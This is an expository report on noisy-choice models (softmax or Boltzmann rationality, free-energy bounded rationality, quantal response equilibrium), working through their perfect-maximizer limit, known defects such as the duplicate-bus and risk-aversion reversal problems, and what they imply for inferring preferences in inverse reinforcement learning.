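# Boltzmann rationality, free-energy bounded rationality and their zero-temperature limit

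## Imperfect choice and the claim that perfect choice is its limit

Boltzmann rationality, free-energy bounded rationality and quantal response equilibrium are mathematical models of agents that choose imperfectly. Economists fit such models to people's behaviour in laboratory games, and AI researchers use them to infer what people want from what they do. Each model has a parameter that sets how reliably an agent picks its best option. At one extreme of this parameter, the agent makes no errors and the model becomes the classical theory of rational choice.

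The classical theory of choice is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as the orthodox account of how one ought to choose under uncertainty. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. An agent maximizes when it picks the action with the highest expected utility.

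In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker either gets wet, worth 0, or stays dry with free hands, worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes it. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and staying dry with free hands 8, the walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so a maximizer leaves it.

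That is advice about what to do. Economists have also used the theory to describe and predict what people do, but according to the same encyclopedia entry, it gets many real-life choices wrong. The entry adds that these failures do not settle whether people should maximize. Still, anyone who wants to describe how people choose needs a different model.

### Why a model of people needs room for error

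Suppose the walker with the original utilities (5, 0 and 10) sees the same forecast on ten mornings and takes the umbrella on seven of them. A maximizer would have taken it on all ten, so the maximization model gives leaving it probability zero. If the mornings are treated as independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each morning's choice, so it is zero too. A single lapse in a thousand mornings would have the same effect. The model can allow such records only if the two actions tie exactly, in which case a maximizer may do either, but a tie is a strange thing to infer about somebody who takes the umbrella on seven mornings out of ten.

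In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reach the same conclusion from experiments on games. They find that their subjects respond to incentives, but that the data are too noisy for any theory that predicts a single action. They therefore call for a statistical theory that gives every action a positive probability.

The idea that fills this gap is older than its use in economics. Goeree and his co-authors trace it to the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), whose work grew out of experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People's answers tracked the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. Replacing intensity with expected utility gives a theory of choice in which better actions are more likely, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. One parameter sets how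 much more likely the better actions are.

The most common version is the softmax rule, or Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × its utility), with β as the parameter. In the original example, the umbrella's utility is higher by 1. At β = 0 this difference has no effect, and the walker takes the umbrella half the time. The walker takes it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 99.3% at β = 5, but the figure stays below 100% for any finite β.

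The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics has the same form as this rule. β is the inverse temperature, and *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) calls 1/β the physical temperature. According to the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, an agent at a high temperature chooses all its actions almost equally often, and as the temperature falls to zero it always chooses the best one. "Zero temperature" therefore means choice without error, and a model's zero-temperature limit is what it predicts as β grows without bound.

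Papers use different names for this parameter. Goeree and his co-authors write λ and call it precision, others call it a rationality coefficient, and some call β itself the temperature even though a larger β makes choice less random. This report uses β for the inverse temperature throughout, so a large β means a low temperature and more reliable choice.

### The limit as a result

Papers that propose these models tend to present the perfect-choice limit as an achievement. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts with an antelope that has to choose which way to flee when a predator appears. If the antelope first considered every possible path, it would probably be eaten before it finished. Deliberation uses resources, which the classical theory ignores. The paper's free-energy rule accounts for them by having the agent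 maximize expected utility minus a penalty, weighted by 1/β, for departing from how it would have acted without deliberating. The abstract states that when computational costs are ignored, the maximum expected utility principle "is recovered".

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, say something similar about games. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily to the others' actual, equally noisy play. The classical counterpart is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by switching strategy alone. According to their abstract, "as the error goes to zero, QRE approaches a subset of Nash equilibria". In the next sentence, they report fitting the model to a variety of experimental data sets. The theorem and the fit are very different kinds of support, which is easy to miss when they appear side by side.

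Later writers repeat the pattern. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Boltzmann rationality, but the first of the "practically useful and theoretically appealing properties" it lists is that choice ranges from completely random at one end of β to deterministic and optimal at the other. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) models an agent as an information channel, with the perfect maximizer "recovered as the infinite-capacity limit". Its description of that limit as "the frictionless corner of a theory whose subject is friction" states the difficulty clearly.

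Two details in these sources should make the limit result less impressive. Goeree and his co-authors say they want a noise parameter partly so that the case of no noise can represent the best responses of a Nash equilibrium. It is not very surprising that a formula has a particular limit when modellers choose it with that limit in mind. Ortega and Braun argue that any real agent is a physical system, and that changing the state of a physical system always has a cost. If they are right, no real agent has a deliberation cost of zero, which is the point where their model and the classical theory coincide.

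### Inferring what a demonstrator wants

This matters mainly when people use the models to infer what someone wants from their choices, rather than only to describe noisy choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens at each step of a task, so it plays the part that utility plays in a single choice. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour is observed.

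The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with plain copying. A program that copies a driver learns to turn right at a particular intersection. An IRL program looks for the features of the driver's route that explain the turn, and those features should be more useful at an intersection the driver never reached.

A record of actions contains no rewards, however. To infer rewards from actions, an algorithm needs a rule for how a demonstrator with given rewards would act, which it then runs backwards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this rule the behavioural model. The ten mornings show that the same behaviour can lead to different inferred rewards under different behavioural models. From seven umbrellas in ten, an algorithm that assumes perfect maximization must infer that the walker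 is exactly indifferent. An algorithm that assumes the softmax rule infers that taking the umbrella has the higher reward, by about 0.85 with β = 1 and about 0.17 with β = 5.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Real demonstrators make mistakes, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts how the field soon moved to noisily rational ones and how several groups arrived at the Boltzmann model at about the same time for different reasons. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current algorithms assume a demonstrator who is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal for an objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.

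Researchers adopted the softmax rule because demonstrators err, and they use it at finite β. The theorem about the limit concerns infinite β. If the model is right at infinite β, which describes nobody, does that give any reason to trust it at the finite values researchers use?

### Consistent, useful, true

Part of the trouble is that the literature praises these models in several ways at once, which could leave a reader with a general impression that they are sound. For example, *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points to studies that used the Boltzmann model to explain how people bet and how they look at adverts, cites Ortega and Braun's derivation as giving the model "a certain theoretical justification", and adds that researchers commonly use it in practice. At least three claims are involved, and different evidence bears on each: that the model is consistent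 with the classical theory, that it is useful to compute with, and that it is true of some agent.

The zero-temperature limit establishes consistency mathematically, so no experiment could overturn it. But consistency is a weak condition, because rules with the same limit can predict different errors, and a model of error is meant to predict them. *Exploration and Exploitation* describes, alongside softmax, a rule that picks an action at random with some small probability ε and otherwise picks the best one. As ε goes to zero, an agent following this rule also becomes a perfect maximizer. While ε is positive, however, the agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one, whereas a softmax agent makes the disastrous one less often.

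The softmax rule is useful partly because it gives every action a positive probability, so a single mistake does not make the analysis fail. It also applies to more than actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), use it as a single formalism for learning rewards from many kinds of human feedback, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list extensions to comparisons between options, explicitly stated reward functions and linguistic utterances. This convenience is probably a large part of why the rule is popular. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) traces its use in machine learning to a device for making a learning program try unfamiliar actions. That device did not have to describe anyone's behavior, and it only later became the standard description of an imperfect demonstrator.

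For some purposes, a model of choice only needs to be useful. Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for doing IRL. Imitation learning aims to reproduce an expert's performance, so the inferred rewards need not be the expert's real ones as long as they help. Preference elicitation aims to find out what the demonstrator actually wants, so a convenient but false assumption about how wants produce behaviour can lead to a wrong answer.

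Preference elicitation needs the model to be true, and this is the claim in most doubt, partly because it is unclear what the randomness represents. When the walker leaves the umbrella at home, this may be a mistake, or the walker's bag may have been full and the observer failed to notice. Goeree et al. allow for both readings and say that economists more often favour unobserved factors. A model could then predict the walker's choices well and still be wrong about how rational the walker is.

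The larger doubt concerns systematic errors. Suppose the walker with the second set of utilities, for whom leaving the umbrella is slightly better (4.4 against 4), treats a 60% chance of rain as if it were 75%. Leaving the umbrella then seems to be worth only 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, so the walker takes the umbrella every day. An observer who applies the softmax rule with the correct forecast cannot explain this by adjusting β, because every positive β makes leaving the umbrella the more likely choice. The observer will conclude that the walker minds rain more, or minds carrying an umbrella less, than the walker really does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite misjudged probabilities, along with framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring, as systematic deviations that count against noisy-rational models. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026), which works within the temperature framework, also acknowledges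 that temperature alone does not capture mistaken beliefs, reasoning that looks only a few steps ahead, or explicit limits on computation.

Boltzmann rationality can be tested by giving people a known reward and checking whether the model predicts what they do. Laidlaw and Dragan point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if the model cannot explain human behaviour when the reward is known, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

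## The softmax rule and its limit

For a choice among n actions, where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the full formula of the softmax rule is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

Dividing each action's weight, exp(βU(a)), by the sum of all the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three actions worth 10, 9 and 0, the rule gives these probabilities:

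| β | Action worth 10 | Action worth 9 | Action worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

At β = 1 the agent picks the worst action about once in 30,000 choices, but it picks the second-best more than a quarter of the time. The odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference in their utilities) to 1, so for a given β they depend only on that difference.

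### Where the formula comes from

Luce derived this form in 1959 from an assumption about choice probabilities alone, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist McFadden (1976), in his survey of such models, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, states roughly that the odds between two options stay the same when more options become available. If someone picks tea over coffee two times out of three, they must still pick tea twice as often as coffee after juice is added to the menu.

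The formula follows provided that no option has probability zero. Let v(a) be the odds of picking a over a fixed reference option. Since the odds never depend on the menu, the probabilities of any two options a and b on any menu are in the ratio v(a) to v(b). The probabilities on a menu add up to 1, so P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum covers every option on the menu. Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so v(a) always equals exp(βU(a)) for some U.

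Treating that U as the expected utility of decision theory is an assumption beyond Luce's axiom. If all utilities are positive, setting v(a) to U(a) raised to the power β also satisfies the axiom and also leads to perfect maximization as β grows. With two actions worth 10 and 9 and β = 1, this rule gives the better action a probability of 0.53, while softmax gives it 0.73.

McFadden's derivation starts from utilities instead. The agent adds a random term to each action's utility and picks the action with the highest total. The terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution. The chance that a term falls below y is exp(−exp(−βy)). The standard deviation of this noise is about 1.28/β, so a large β means little noise.

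To derive the softmax formula, let T(a) be the total of action a and let S(a) = exp(−βT(a)), so that the highest total has the lowest S. By the Gumbel formula, the chance that S(a) exceeds s is exp(−s × exp(βU(a))), which is the distribution of the waiting time for an event with constant rate exp(βU(a)). Among several such events, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax formula. McFadden's survey credits a demonstration of this kind to A. Marley and adds the converse, that if the random terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution yields Luce's formula.

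The derivation also allows a reading in which nobody makes mistakes. McFadden points out that drawing a new utility function for one person at every choice is formally equivalent to sampling people from a population whose utility functions differ but stay fixed. On this reading, everyone maximizes perfectly at any β. The parameter measures how similar people's tastes are, and the limit describes a population with identical tastes.

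### A proof of the limit

Let a* be the best of n actions, and suppose that every other action is worth at least Δ less, with Δ above zero. Dividing all the weights by the weight of a* leaves the probabilities unchanged. The weight of a* becomes 1, and every other weight becomes at most exp(−βΔ). An error means picking one of the other n − 1 actions, and the sum of all the weights is at least 1, so

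P(error) ≤ (n − 1) exp(−βΔ).

For fixed n and Δ, this goes to zero as β grows, so the agent becomes a perfect maximizer in the limit. Ortega and Braun also give the opposite limit, in which β goes to minus infinity and the agent always picks the worst action.

In the example with utilities 10, 9 and 0, the bound at β = 5 is 0.0135 and the true chance of error is 0.0067. At β = 0.1 the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

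The bound also gives a β large enough to keep the error rate below a chosen level. In this example, β = 5.3 is enough to keep errors below 1%. If the second-best action were worth 9.99, the bound would give β = 530. No single β makes the agent reliable in every problem, because two actions can always be close enough in value for the agent to pick the worse one almost half the time. However, the agent loses little by confusing two nearly equal actions. With two actions, the average loss is Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which is at most about 0.28/β for any Δ.

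The agent loses more when it has many actions to choose from. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than each alternative, and β = 5. With one alternative, the agent picks the best action 99.3% of the time, but with a million alternatives it does so only about once in 6,700 choices, and so loses nearly 1 on average.

### Ties and units

The proof assumes a single best action. If k actions tie for the best, their weights are equal at every β, so each has probability 1/k in the limit. For example, an agent facing utilities of 10, 10 and 0 chooses each of the first two actions with probability 1/2 in the limit. Expected utility theory also permits always taking the first, or choosing between the two with a biased coin, so the limit selects one of many ways to maximize expected utility.

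The units of utility matter more in practice. β only multiplies utility in the formula, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 1, the walker whose two actions are worth 5 and 4 takes the umbrella 73% of the time. If the observer writes the same preferences as 10 and 8, the figure becomes 88%. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the division.

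In expected utility theory, doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, point out that preferences fix differences in expected utility only up to a scaling factor, so any model that adds noise to these differences is partly arbitrary. Saying "this person has β = 1" is meaningless without fixed units of utility, and a higher β makes one person more reliable than another only if both people's utilities are in the same units. A perfect maximizer makes the same choice in any units, so this problem is easy to overlook when thinking about the limit.

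### One bus or ten

Suppose a commuter values driving 1 unit more than taking the bus, and β = 1. If there is one bus, the probability of driving is e/(e + 1) = 0.73. If ten identical buses leave from the same stop at the same time and the analyst lists each as a separate option, the probability drops to e/(e + 10) = 0.21, although the extra buses make no difference to the commuter. At β = 5 the two probabilities are 0.993 and 0.937, and both approach 1 as β goes to infinity.

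The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's model in 1960. As McFadden summarizes it, the model gives two options too high a combined probability when people see them as similar. McFadden illustrates the problem with people who are, on average, indifferent between a pony and a bicycle. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, one would expect half to still choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle. But Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the pony and the first bicycle even, so it gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

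The softmax rule exactly satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in Luce's sense of the term, and Debreu objected to this property. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes the principle to Debreu and lists it as one that Boltzmann rationality violates, which is incorrect under Luce's definition.

The problem comes from the random terms in McFadden's derivation. If the commuter dislikes the idea of a bus this morning, the dislike should apply to all ten. But the derivation gives each bus its own independent term, and the commuter can pick the bus with the highest draw. Ten buses therefore act like a single bus worth ln(10)/β more. At β = 1 this bonus is 2.3, which outweighs the car's advantage of 1. The bonus shrinks to zero as β grows, so the problem vanishes in the limit unless the car and the bus are worth exactly the same. In that case, the car's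 probability against ten buses is one in eleven at every β.

The preferences an analyst infers depend on how the options are listed. Suppose the commuter drives on 73% of days and spreads the other days evenly over the ten buses. An analyst who lists one bus infers that driving is worth 1 more than the bus, while one who lists all ten infers that driving is worth 3.3 more than each bus. It is fairly obvious which list is better for buses, but a robot arm can reach a cup along thousands of slightly different paths, and it is much less clear what should count as one option.

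Replacing the Gumbel noise with another distribution does not solve the bicycle problem as long as the terms stay independent. McFadden shows that the problem affects every model in which the probabilities depend only on the options' average utilities, including the simple version with normally distributed noise. To fix it, a model has to allow the noise terms of similar options to be correlated.

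The standard fix is the nested logit model ("logit" is the economists' name for softmax). McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* relaxes the independence assumption to allow for perceived similarities and applies the logit formula to groups of similar options. In the bus example, the ten buses form one group, which competes with the car as if it were a single option worth (μ/β) × ln(10) more than one bus. The parameter μ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more alike the buses are. At μ = 1 the model is ordinary softmax, and the probability of choosing the car is again 0.21. At μ = 0.2 the probability is 0.63, and as μ approaches 0 it approaches 0.73, its value with only one bus.

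Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, instead allow the noise terms of different options to be correlated. They call independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations", but grant that the logit model's computational simplicity makes it extremely attractive. Their probit model and the nested model both give up some of that simplicity. The nested model also requires someone to decide which options belong together, since a record of choices does not identify the groups.

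### Risk aversion that raises the predicted risk

The softmax rule has a stranger defect when the options are gambles. A person is risk-averse if they would accept a sure sum smaller than a gamble's average payout instead of the gamble. Economists often model this with the utility function u(m) = m^(1−ω)/(1−ω) for an amount of money m, where a larger ω means more risk aversion and ω = 0 means caring only about the average payout. (At ω = 1 the function is the logarithm of m.) Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the standard models of noisy choice can predict more risky choices as ω rises, rather than fewer.

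The working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), opens with a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A perfect maximizer takes the gamble if ω is below 0.19 and the $5 if it is above. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives the following predictions for four people:

| Risk aversion ω | Sure sum the person values as much as the gamble | Predicted chance of taking the gamble |
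|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

The last person considers the gamble barely better than a dollar, yet the model predicts that they will turn down $5 for it almost half the time. The units of utility are again the cause. When ω is large, u flattens out quickly, so the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 are close together. The utility gap between the $5 and the gamble is 1.27 at ω = 0.75 but only 0.22 at ω = 5. With β fixed, a smaller gap brings the choice probabilities closer to 50/50. In the zero-temperature limit, only the sign of the gap matters, so all three risk-averse people take the $5 every time.

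Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for this utility function and another common one, the same reversal occurs with every pair of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. Beyond some level of ω, the predicted chance of taking the riskier gamble rises with ω. Their proof covers any independent, identically distributed noise added to utilities, so it includes softmax. They find a similar reversal for patience, where people who dislike delay more can be predicted to choose the later payment more often. With the payments that experimenters normally use, this happens only at implausibly high levels of impatience.

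Because of the reversal, one observed frequency can fit two very different people. Someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have ω = 2, or could have ω of about 0.32 and value the gamble at $3.89. At β = 1, no level of risk aversion brings the predicted frequency below about 22%, so the model poorly describes someone who takes the gamble one time in twenty.

Apesteguia and Ballester propose moving the noise from the utilities to the preference parameter. In their random parameter model, the person's ω varies a little from choice to choice, and the person perfectly maximizes the resulting utility function each time. In the example, the person takes the gamble whenever ω falls below 0.19, which becomes less likely as the average ω rises. With logistic noise of scale 1 on ω, the four people in the table take the gamble 55%, 36%, 14% and 0.8% of the time. However, if one option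 is better at every value of ω, the model predicts that nobody ever picks the other, and people sometimes do. The proposed remedy is to add a small fixed probability that the person does the opposite of what they intended.

Apesteguia and Ballester then fitted both models to the choices of 253 Danish adults in an experiment with real gambles. The estimated ω was 0.66 with noise on the utilities and 0.75 with noise on the parameter. For the most risk-averse fifth of the subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. They call the gap a bias in the standard model, and it is in the direction their theorems predict. But nobody knows the subjects' true risk aversion, so the data show only that the estimate depends on where the analyst puts the noise, and that the effect is larger for more risk-averse people.

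Keffert and Schweizer think the criticism is right about the standard model but demands too much of models in general. If we add a little extra risk to only the best outcomes of a gamble, a moderately risk-averse person clearly prefers the original. An extremely risk-averse person considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is the same in both gambles, so is nearly indifferent between them. It is therefore reasonable for a model to predict that this person chooses almost at random, even though a less risk-averse person would choose the safer gamble more often.

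That defence fails in the $5 example, where the extremely risk-averse person would give up almost $4 to avoid the gamble. Keffert and Schweizer propose measuring the strength of a preference in money and adding the noise to that measure. When one option is a sure sum, as here, we can do this by comparing the $5 with the sums in the middle column of the table. With β = 1 per dollar, the four people then take the gamble 87%, 4.4%, 2.0% and 1.8% of the time, so the reversal is gone.

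They also went back to the Danish data and estimated a separate noise level for each person. The standard model's estimates of risk aversion then mostly agreed with those of the alternatives. When they instead assumed one level for everybody, the estimates bunched together in a narrow range, because any given level suits only people with a limited range of attitudes to risk. A β that fits one person's choices can therefore give badly wrong predictions for someone else, even if that person is no more careless.

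## The free-energy rule and its default distribution

The softmax rule does not account for habit. At β = 0 it assigns equal probability to every option the analyst has listed, but a regular at a restaurant who orders without thinking will probably get the usual dish. The free-energy rule accounts for habit by penalizing departures from the default distribution, p0, which gives the probabilities of the agent's actions without deliberation.

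### The objective and its solution

To measure the departure, the rule uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a choice distribution p and a default p0, this is

D(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)),

where the sum runs over all actions x. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, as here, 0.69 units make one bit.

Suppose a diner's default is to order pasta 90% of the time and fish and soup 5% each. Always ordering pasta has a divergence of log(1/0.9) = 0.11 from this default, while always ordering fish has a divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.0. The less often the diner orders a dish by default, the larger the penalty for always ordering it.

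The agent picks the p that maximizes

F(p) = Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) D(p‖p0).

The second term is the information cost, which stands for the time, effort or other resources an agent uses to tell better options from worse ones. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) treats the divergence as a proxy for any such resource, because an agent that uses more of the resource should be able to process more information.

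Let fish have utility 10, pasta 9 and soup 0, with β = 1. Following the default gives an expected utility of 8.6 with no penalty. Always ordering fish gives 10 minus a penalty of 3.0, or 7.0, which is worse than following the default. The best policy orders fish 13% of the time and pasta almost all the rest, for an expected utility of 9.13 and a penalty of 0.10.

To find the best policy in general, let

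q(x) = p0(x)exp(βU(x))/Z,

where Z is the sum of p0(x)exp(βU(x)) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β) log(q(x)/p0(x)) + (1/β) log Z. If we substitute this for U(x) in the objective, the p0 terms cancel and leave

F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(p‖q).

Only the last term depends on p. For positive β, it lowers F unless p equals q, so q is the unique solution. If p0 is uniform, it multiplies every weight by the same constant. This constant cancels when we divide by Z, leaving the softmax rule.

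Gottwald and Braun reach the same formula by having the agent maximize expected utility while keeping the divergence below a fixed limit. The limit and the utilities then determine β. In the example, a diner limited to a divergence of 0.096 has β = 1. If the observer multiplies all the utilities by ten, the same limit gives β = 0.1 and the same distribution of orders. An information limit therefore avoids the problem that β has no meaning until someone fixes the units of utility.

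### Habits and buses

A default acts like a bonus added to utility. The weight p0(x)exp(βU(x)) equals exp(β × (U(x) + log(p0(x))/β)), so the free-energy rule is a softmax rule in which each action's utility includes an extra log(p0(x))/β. At β = 1, the diner's habit adds 2.9 to pasta's utility relative to fish, which outweighs the fish's advantage of 1. Ortega and Braun noted in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) that changing the initial distribution is equivalent to changing a utility. An observer therefore cannot tell a habit from a taste at a single β. The observer can distinguish them only when β changes, because the bonus shrinks as β grows, while a real taste does not.

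The default can also solve the problem of the ten identical buses. If the commuter's default is to drive half the time, and the ten buses share the other half, the probability of driving at β = 1 is 0.73, exactly as with one bus. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that dividing an option into finer ones need not affect the agent's decision effort. But this works only if p0 divides the option's original probability among its parts. A uniform p0 over all eleven vehicles brings the problem back, so the modeller still has to find out what the commuter does by default.

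### Three agents in one formula

With the diner's default and utilities, the rule gives these probabilities:

| β | Fish (worth 10) | Pasta (worth 9) | Soup (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.000006 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

At β = 0 the diner simply follows p0. The limits at plus and minus infinity are the same as for softmax: always the fish and always the soup. Ortega and Braun call an agent that always picks the worst option "anti-rational". (For negative β, the formula gives the distribution that minimizes F.)

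The formula's perfect-maximizer case shows only that the rule is consistent with expected utility theory. It is not evidence about how people choose, because the same algebra also produces the anti-rational case, which nobody would take as evidence that people seek the worst outcomes. Negative values of β are also used in this theory to describe pessimism about chance events, but that use does not help justify the rule as an account of how people choose.

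The maximizing limit also cannot be used to choose the default. Suppose the diner's default were 90% soup, with 5% each for fish and pasta. At β = 1, the probability of ordering fish would be 73% instead of 13%, but in the limit the diner always orders fish under either default.

### When the best action is out of reach

How near the agent gets to perfection at a finite β depends on the default probability of the best action, x*. A policy of always taking x* would score U(x*) − log(1/p0(x*))/β on the objective. The free-energy policy scores at least as much, and its expected utility is no lower than its score because the information cost is never negative. The loss in expected utility is therefore at most

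log(1/p0(x*))/β.

For the diner, the bound is 3.0/β. At β = 5 it is 0.60, and the actual loss is 0.11. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the best action's default probability, it grows slowly as that probability shrinks. If the probability is one in a million, the bound is 13.8/β, which still goes to zero as β grows.

An action with zero default probability has zero weight at every β. Gottwald and Braun note that the divergence is well defined only if the agent never takes such an action. Ortega and Braun state the limit without this condition, but the limit fails if p0 excludes the best action.

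Suppose the restaurant also has a special, worth 20 to the diner, on a blackboard by the door. If the diner's default gives the special a probability of one in a million, the diner orders it about 5% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 2. If the diner has never noticed the blackboard and the default probability is zero, the diner never orders the special. In the zero-temperature limit, this diner always orders fish, getting 10 less per visit than a true maximizer.

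Ortega and colleagues describe a search procedure that makes the reason clearer. The agent draws an option at random from p0, accepts it with probability exp(−β(U* − U(x))), where U* is the highest utility on offer, and draws again if it rejects the option. The accepted options follow the free-energy distribution exactly. Without the special, the diner at β = 1 accepts fish whenever it is drawn and pasta 37% of the time, and needs 2.6 draws on average. As β goes to infinity, the diner accepts only fish and needs 20 draws on average. If the best dish had a default probability of one in a million, the diner would need a million draws on average, and a dish with a default probability of zero is never drawn.

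Zero probabilities can also result from a sensible choice of default. Gottwald and Braun consider an agent that tunes its default to the range of situations it faces. The best default is then the agent's average behaviour across those situations, weighted by how often they occur. For example, suppose half of a walker's days are wet. A jacket is worth 9 in any weather, a T-shirt is worth 10 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, and a raincoat is worth 10 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. Moving a little default probability from the jacket to the T-shirt helps only if (exp(β) + exp(−9β))/2 is more than 1, which requires a β above about 0.69. The same threshold applies to the raincoat. Below it, the best default gives the T-shirt and the raincoat zero probability, so the walker wears the jacket every day.

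If β then rises while the default stays the same, the walker always wears the jacket and gets 9 a day, while a maximizer gets 10. To choose perfectly, the walker would need a different default as well as a higher β.

The default also affects the agent's choice in the limit when the best actions tie. If fish and pasta were both worth 10, the odds between them would stay at 1 to 18 at every β. By Ortega and colleagues' formula, the limiting agent chooses evenly among the best actions only if p0 gives those actions equal probability, though they describe the choice as even without stating this condition.

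### The same behaviour at any temperature

In these examples we knew the diner's utilities, default and β, but an observer in the restaurant sees only the orders. Ortega and colleagues show how little the orders reveal, using what they call equivalent decision problems. Two problems with the same default are equivalent if they lead to the same choice probabilities and the agent puts the same overall value on being allowed to choose. That value is (1/β) log Z, the highest attainable F. Call it C. To change β to a new value β′ without changing the behaviour or C, replace each utility U(x) with

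V(x) = C + (β/β′) × (U(x) − C).

In the original example C is 9.04, and each of the following diners orders fish 13% of the time and pasta 87%:

| β | Utility of fish | Utility of pasta | Utility of soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.52 | 9.02 | 4.52 |
| 1000 | 9.036 | 9.035 | 9.026 |
| −1 | 8.07 | 9.07 | 18.07 |

The diner with β = 1000 has a very low temperature but barely cares what to eat, and the diner with β = −1 loves soup but almost never orders it. Ortega and colleagues also include a negative value in their illustration of the transformation. So without a further assumption, the diner's orders don't show how close the diner is to the zero-temperature limit, or even whether the diner prefers fish to soup. Within the theory, the transformation is convenient because it lets one plan combine steps with different temperatures.

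In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues concede more generally that behaviour is only ever optimal relative to some objective, and that an objective can be constructed to make any policy optimal. Under the free-energy rule, an observed policy p is exactly optimal if U(x) = log(p(x)/p0(x))/β for every action the agent takes, where β is any positive number and p0 is any default distribution that gives those actions positive probability. Actions the agent never takes need a utility of minus infinity or a default probability of zero. This construction works even if the agent chose by flipping a coin, so a perfect fit to one set of choice frequencies is no evidence that the agent was trading utility against information.

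In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) describe an agent that tries to maximize expected utility and runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the agent appears to optimize free energy, but it does not make this trade-off deliberately. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that calculating the trade-off would itself take resources, but it makes checking the observer's description more important.

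### Measuring time and habits

The natural way to test the free-energy rule is to measure β and p0 separately, or at least to vary one of them deliberately. If β reflects the resources available for deliberation, giving people less time should lower β without changing their utilities, and their choices should move towards the same default whatever the problem. Behaviour could contradict this prediction because the analyst cannot choose new utilities for each condition.

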